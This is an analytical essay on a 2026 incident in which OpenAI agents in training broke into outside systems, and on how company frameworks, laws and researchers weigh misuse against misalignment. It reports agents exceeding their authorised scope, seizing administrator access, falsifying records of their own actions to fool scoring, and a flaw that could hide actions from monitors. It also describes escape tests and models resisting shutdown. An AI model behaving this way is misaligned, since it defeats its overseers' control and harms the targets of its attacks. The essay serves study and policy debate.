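After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

On 20 September, with new controls in place, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began investigating three minutes after that, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Mediafax reports that the system had not rated all such cases as severely as OpenAI expected.

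OpenAI announced a second, broader pause five days later, covering the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

Both pauses are over. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not say so publicly until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's count of 11 days, while California's lawsuit gives five. OpenAI and California seem to be counting from different dates, since 1 October is 11 days after the agent got out and six days after the announcement. The model involved will not go back into training.

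OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI appears to have skipped that version, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes as the successor to September's GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's most capable public model is more capable than it was before the second pause.

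### Loss of control or careless engineering

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI gave a narrower account but confirmed the main point, saying that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

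Others blame the people in charge at OpenAI, who they say gave capable agents a hard goal, set poor limits and did not watch them closely enough. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by IANS's security advisers, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the attack the "predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth before safety.

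Russell explains the cause in much the same way, saying that the agents attacked because OpenAI had asked them to do well in an exam. The two sides mainly disagree about whether better engineering will be enough as agents become more capable. Russell doubts that anyone knows how to keep power over systems far more powerful than people. If the critics of OpenAI's management are right, the ordinary remedies of clearer limits and faster responses should work.

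Some of the disagreement also comes from the term "loss of control". A United Nations scientific panel on AI uses it for when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, since they had a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming. It could stop them once it knew what they were doing. But activity on the message board had already fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended and six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them.

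Poor supervision explains why the break-in went unnoticed for so long, but not why agents that had recognised the attack as unauthorised went ahead with it. OpenAI accepts both criticisms. According to CyberScoop, it called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, have described it as a warning shot. Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, added that it "might be the last one we get".

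Researchers could help separate the two readings by giving the same model the same impossible exercises, telling it plainly that other companies' systems are off limits, and letting it report that an exercise cannot be solved. If almost every agent stayed within its task, that would suggest the July agents mainly lacked clear limits. If many acknowledged the rule and broke it anyway, Russell's description would fit better.

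OpenAI has run a similar test. When it tested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and scaffold of its public ChatGPT product, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That favours the engineering reading, although OpenAI changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so the result does not show which mattered. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough. It would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found the Hugging Face login details that the others then used.

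The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists further questions that METR wants investigators to answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. Suppose OpenAI trained a similar model without rewarding any cheating. If the new model kept to its tasks, the July behaviour would look like the result of a training mistake that developers can correct. If it found other ways to exceed its limits, developers would have to doubt that they could correct each fault as it appeared.

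Evidence that agents hide from the people supervising them would be the strongest support for Russell. METR found that the July agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked contained false entries. These were small, obvious trials, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In October METR and Redwood reported a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, but this didn't show that any agent had used it.

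Outside researchers may soon be able to look for such evidence directly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

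## How the two risks are weighed in company rules, in law and in argument

The largest AI companies publish rules that name the dangers they test their models for and the safeguards they add when a model is capable enough to pose those dangers. No company can prepare for everything, so the dangers it chooses also show how it weighs misuse against harm that its systems might do unprompted. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Five months later Google DeepMind added persuasion to its list.

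### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to making that harm possible.
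3. Severe: the harm would reach the scale in the definition.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

The three abilities that qualified were helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked until then, did not qualify, and OpenAI did not explain which criteria it failed. The influence campaigns that OpenAI has exposed would probably fail at least two criteria, because their harm was far from severe in this sense and little of it was new. Russian operators had already run a fake news outlet in 2020.

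OpenAI said that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing where AI-made content comes from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would still restrict political campaigning with its tools and investigate influence operations.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when OpenAI dropped the category. Under the old rules, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, so a persuasion rating one step higher could have blocked a release. The timing does not prove that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid such a block, but OpenAI gave up the limit not long before it might have mattered, since later trials found that models could out-argue debating champions.

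The fifth criterion also makes harms that build up slowly less likely to qualify. Annual losses from fraud, for example, could grow a little every year until the total was enormous. Fraud might still never qualify, because the harm would never be instantaneous and banks and police could always do something about it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that hacking is the only tracked ability that triggers OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that a system does unprompted. Once a model reaches the level OpenAI calls "High" for hacking, OpenAI requires these safeguards before large-scale use inside the company. A model that reaches High for biology needs only protection against theft and misuse. OpenAI made long-range autonomy a "research category", which means it studies the ability but has not settled how to measure the danger.

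OpenAI had nevertheless foreseen something like the July 2026 break-in. Its framework warned that a model able both to hack and to act for long periods without direction might get past the sealed environments and monitoring meant to contain it. But OpenAI required the safeguards only for large-scale internal use and for release, and the July agents were being tested.

### Why Google added it

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google's threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. They said it built on Google's research into how AI manipulates people. The threshold concerns influence over a series of interactions, which fits the persuasion trials' finding that models were more convincing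 in conversation than in a single message. A campaign of short comments that few people read would fall well below the threshold.

Google also extended its rules to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that in tests, some recent models had plotted and deceived to achieve their goals. Flynn and colleagues gave the further reason that developers would probably use advanced models to build more AI, and a model acting without direction could do harm there. Google therefore began to require a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before large-scale internal use of such models as well as before release.

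The two companies disagree more about what a company should prepare for than about the evidence on persuasion. Neither pointed to severe harm that a persuasive model had already caused. OpenAI includes a danger only if the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy, while Google requires only a foreseeable path to severe harm. Google's commitment is also tentative, as it labels its manipulation threshold exploratory (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

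Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026 and still the newest edition in late September, added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness when Google cannot rule out that the model's abilities would significantly undermine human control. A member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the lower thresholds in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but finds this definition vague because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold.

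OpenAI and Google both measure some dangerous abilities against a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A rival's release therefore cannot lower these measurements. But both companies allow the baseline to change when they decide which safeguards are enough.

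OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google may judge that its own release adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, and it sets no such conditions on that judgment.

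### Anthropic and the threat of sabotage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy also sets rules for outside review of the reports.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitments in version 3.0 that Anthropic made regardless of what its competitors do. When a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain filters, access controls and security at a set standard. When a model reaches the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors them. When a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic will pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap.

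Anthropic promises specific protections against weapons, but for sabotage by its own model it promises an account of the problem. This may be because companies have filtered customers' requests for years but have had much less practice restraining agents. Anthropic has also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and has published one for Opus 4.6. These reports let outsiders find mistakes in the company's reasoning, but they do not stop an agent from committing sabotage. None of the thresholds GovAI describes concerns persuasion or fraud.

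### Changes since the Hugging Face break-in

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It did so partly because of the break-in and partly because its Astra model was close to "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the framework.

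The 2025 rules committed OpenAI to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September the company judged, under the existing framework, that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was therefore applying its strictest rule for the first time while still rewriting it.

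OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Such a rule would apply during training, the stage at which an OpenAI agent had reached an outside chatbot eight days earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, and it was still working on a framework to codify them.

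On 30 November OpenAI went further and called on the leading developers to agree on common limits, according to RBC-Ukraine. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, it would have to show that it could monitor its systems' behaviour well enough.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, combined with other tests, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average loss per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a perplexity of 2, and better predictors score lower. Because perplexity describes the text predictor, it can miss differences between agents built from it. If developers built two agents from the same predictor and trained only one in a way that rewarded cheating, the predictor's perplexity would not show which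 one it was. OpenAI accepts that no measure of intelligence guarantees control.

### What the law names

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published a month earlier, gives developers one way to comply. Developers who follow it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

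In the Code, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and "harmful manipulation" means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer that follows the Code has to assess manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Code and a Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Other developers have built the Code's four risk categories into their main rules or arrived at the same ones. For example, METR (2025) reproduces a company framework that assesses all four.

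The Act may have a gap for agents. It generally exempts research and testing on a model before the model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far these duties apply to a model like the one behind most of the July break-in, which OpenAI never intended to release.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Fraud against many separate victims would rarely qualify, because the damage has to come from one incident.

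The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses evidence and imposes no duties. It does not rank misuse and malfunctions against each other.

| Rules | Persuasion and manipulation | Harm a system does unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Left to usage rules and investigations | Safeguards required at the High level for hacking |
| Google, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold | Thresholds for automated AI research and for stealth |
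| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold in GovAI's account | Thresholds for sabotage and automated AI research |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers must assess it | Developers must assess loss of control |
| California's law | Not named | Covers unsupervised attacks and escape from control |

### How to compare a common harm with a rare one

None of these rules provides a formula for comparing many small harms with a rare large one. To compare them, a developer needs to know how often each harm happens, how severe it is, whether it can be reversed, how much the model adds to it, and how good the evidence is for each answer.

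There is fairly good evidence on how often fraud happens and how severe it is, because victims lose definite sums and banks and police record many of the cases. Victims sometimes recover their money, so part of the harm is reversible. The model's contribution is harder to establish. The Date Bait scammers used ChatGPT at every stage, but nobody knows how many of their victims would have paid without it.

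There is no data on how often an agent would cause a very large accident. Agents have broken into real systems, but the known damage has been limited. Anyone estimating the risk has to start from those smaller incidents and guess how often one would become a disaster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters using a certain model succeed 1,000 times a year and take $50,000 each time, and that 20 percent of the loss is due to the model.

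1,000 × $50,000 × 20% = $10 million a year

Suppose also that an agent built on the same model might cause an accident that does $5 billion in damage. The expected yearly cost of the accident is $5 billion multiplied by the chance that it happens in a given year. This exceeds the $10 million cost of the fraud only if that chance is above 0.2 percent ($10 million divided by $5 billion).

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected cost per year | Compared with the fraud |
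|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 million | One twentieth |
| 0.2% | $10 million | Equal |
| 1% | $50 million | 5 times |
| 5% | $250 million | 25 times |

The figure of 20 percent is also uncertain. If the model's share of the fraud could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, the cost due to the model ranges from $2.5 million to $25 million, and the break-even chance of an accident ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. That is a factor of ten, while the chances of an accident in the table differ by a factor of 500, and reasonable people could defend any of them. So the ranking of the two risks depends mostly on the chance of an accident, which is the least well-known number.

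Waiting for evidence would take too long. A developer would need about 1,500 years without an accident before it could say with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of one was below 0.2 percent. If the chance were exactly 0.2 percent, there would still be a 5 percent probability of going that long without an accident.

Smaller incidents offer a quicker way to estimate the chance of a disaster. If agents cause 100 minor break-ins a year and one in 50,000 grows into a disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.2 percent. Investigators cannot directly observe how often break-ins grow into disasters either, but they can study how close each one came by asking what the agents could reach, what stopped them, and whether the same barrier would work again. This would improve the estimate more than gathering more opinions about the overall chance.

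If victims recover 30 percent of their losses, the fraud costs $7 million and the break-even chance of an accident falls to 0.14 percent. The accident's expected cost also leaves out that the loss would come all at once. A company worth $1 billion might be able to pay an average of $10 million a year, but it could not pay for a $5 billion accident, so other people would bear most of the damage.

The accident is large enough to count as a catastrophe under Californian law but falls far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. The frauds meet neither standard, and would not even if there were ten times as many.

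Even with a reliable ranking of the two risks, a developer would need to know how much harm each safeguard prevents before deciding where to spend money. Suppose the accident has a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, so its expected cost is $5 million a year, half that of the fraud. Spending $1 million on screening would prevent a tenth of the fraud and save $1 million. Spending the same amount on limiting what agents can reach would halve the chance of the accident and save $2.5 million, so it is the better choice even though fraud is the larger problem.

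### Is ordinary caution enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would object to putting a guessed probability into such a calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because organisations changed slowly. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They favour policies that make society more resilient whatever happens over policies that depend on a forecast.

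On misuse, they argue that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be marketing or phishing, depending on who sends it and why. They conclude that defences work better after the text is generated, for example in the recipient's email filter. The cases mostly support this. GTG-1002's cover story fooled Claude, but basic precautions by the group's targets could still have limited the damage.

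Their argument about misalignment has held up less well. They expect a system that misinterprets its goals to fail in small ways first, and they expect companies not to trust it with important work. OpenAI's agents showed small warning signs before the break-in, but OpenAI missed or misread them. The harm also came during a test, before OpenAI had trusted the agents with anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-in was a result of bad engineering and that ordinary security practice would have prevented it. Break-ins fell when OpenAI used its public product's instructions and scaffold, which supports that reply. Still, the break-in resolved one uncertainty of the kind they describe, because it showed that the chance of agents attacking a company without orders is above zero. The chance of a catastrophe remains as speculative as they say.

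### Are language agents safer than the alternatives?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around language models are comparatively safe. The agents they describe store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to reason about them.

They compared a language agent with an agent that learns its goals entirely through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning agent is prone to reward hacking and may learn an unintended goal, as the coin-collecting agent did. Its goals are also hard to read from its parameters. A user can simply tell a language agent what to do and can read its plan before it acts.

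The agents that companies now sell fit this description only partly. They take instructions in words, but developers also train them with reinforcement learning, which brings back the problem of reward hacking, as the July break-in showed. The claim about readable plans has held up better. METR could work out from the agents' written reasoning why they attacked, although a readable plan prevents harm only if a person or program reads it in time.

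Inchul Yum replied in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (2024) that an agent which is easy to align is also easy to align with destructive aims. If a hospital can make an agent pursue its goals by describing them in English, a terrorist group can too. Yum added that some of the resulting harm might be irreversible, so the benefits of language agents may not outweigh it.

Yum's reply does not refute the argument about accidents, because a language agent might be both less likely to misunderstand a well-meaning user and more useful to a criminal. ChaosGPT shows that giving an agent a destructive goal takes little effort, and GTG-1002 shows that capable attackers can benefit from using agents. As in the worked example, whether the total risk falls depends on how much of it comes from accidents and how much from malicious builders.

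The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues take the opposite view from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals and the ability to act, and that people could permanently lose control of such a system. They propose instead building a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own.

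Developers could also keep using agents and have a Scientist AI check each action an agent proposes. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the scaffold would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. For example, if the limit were 0.1 percent and the Scientist AI estimated a 2 percent probability of serious harm from logging in to another company's server, the scaffold would block the login.

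The history of GPT-4 suggests an objection to the Scientist AI proposal. Within days, people turned GPT-4 from a text predictor into an agent by asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Anyone with free access to a Scientist AI could try the same, so its safety would depend partly on controlling who used it and what they connected it to. An accurate answer about how to make a weapon would also help a terrorist even if the system had no goals. The proposal therefore addresses the dangers in the right-hand column of the table but leaves most of the misuse in the left-hand column unaddressed.

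### Whether anyone has to choose

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Are Large Language Models Worth It?* (2025) that researchers who study present harms and those who study future harms should stop dismissing each other's concerns. He thinks both kinds of harm are serious enough to work on now.

Some abilities contribute to both dangers. In a separate 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues gave language models a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. Without human help, several models found sensitive personal information that a criminal could use for blackmail, including evidence of an executive's affair with another employee. Anyone could already read the emails, but paying someone to search every employee's messages for secrets would rarely have been worth it. An AI agent pursuing its own goal could use the same ability to pressure the people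 supervising it.

A test of whether a model can find such secrets would therefore be informative about both misuse and misalignment. Research on monitoring would be too, since a program that detects the steps of a break-in can report it whether or not a person ordered it.

Carlini's position is harder to apply when work on the two dangers does not overlap. An investigator who spends a month tracing fake accounts cannot also spend it on an agent's training data, so someone has to decide how many people do each job. The position is a good argument against ignoring either danger, but it does not determine how to divide a budget between them.

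### Remedies for one danger that miss the other

OpenAI's 2025 framework has separate safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models. OpenAI can guard against a malicious user by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving access only to customers it trusts. It can guard against a misaligned model by improving the model's alignment, having people and other AI systems supervise its actions, or building the surrounding system so that the model cannot do harm.

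| Remedy | Effect on a malicious customer | Effect on the developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each customer | Keeps many attackers out | None |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Helps unless the request looks harmless | Limited, since nobody has asked for harm |
| Sealing the test environment | None once the customer has access | Limits what agents can reach |
| Monitoring actions across many steps | Can reveal an attack split into small jobs | Can stop an agent that exceeds its task |
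| Better security at the target | Makes the attack harder | Makes the attack harder |

Google used several of these remedies for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld the model from the public for the time being. According to Hindustan Times' *AI and cybersecurity weekly*, Google also trained Argon to refuse help with cyberattacks and weapons, and made it more resistant to hidden instructions in the material it processes.

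Other measures address the model's own behaviour. Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions, and stops it if it goes beyond what the user intended. Google also seals off its test environments before high-risk training or evaluation begins. Of all these measures, only the monitoring and the sealed environments could have hindered a break-in like the one in July.

Google's written rules make a similar distinction. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as the one for hacking, Google requires safeguards on its use only when it releases the model outside the company. For models that can speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use. It doesn't require these safeguards during further development, but it does require security for the model's weights throughout. A company could follow the rules on misuse exactly and still run a dangerous test on its own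 computers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls for different safeguards at each stage: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets terms for the outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's systems, which can include agents that customers never use. The terms include a secure workspace on site, a way to resolve disputes, and rules on when the organisations can publish.

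The remedies also burden a company in different ways, because restricting access reduces its sales, while monitoring its own agents leaves less computing power for research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Customers and regulators can see whether a company has released a model, but they cannot easily see whether it has kept up the monitoring.

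Holding back a release may shift the danger inside the company. While the public waits for a model, the developer's staff can keep testing it, training it and using it for their own work, often with more computing power and fewer restrictions than any customer would have. Nobody outside can misuse the model during that time, but agents built on it can still escape the company's control.
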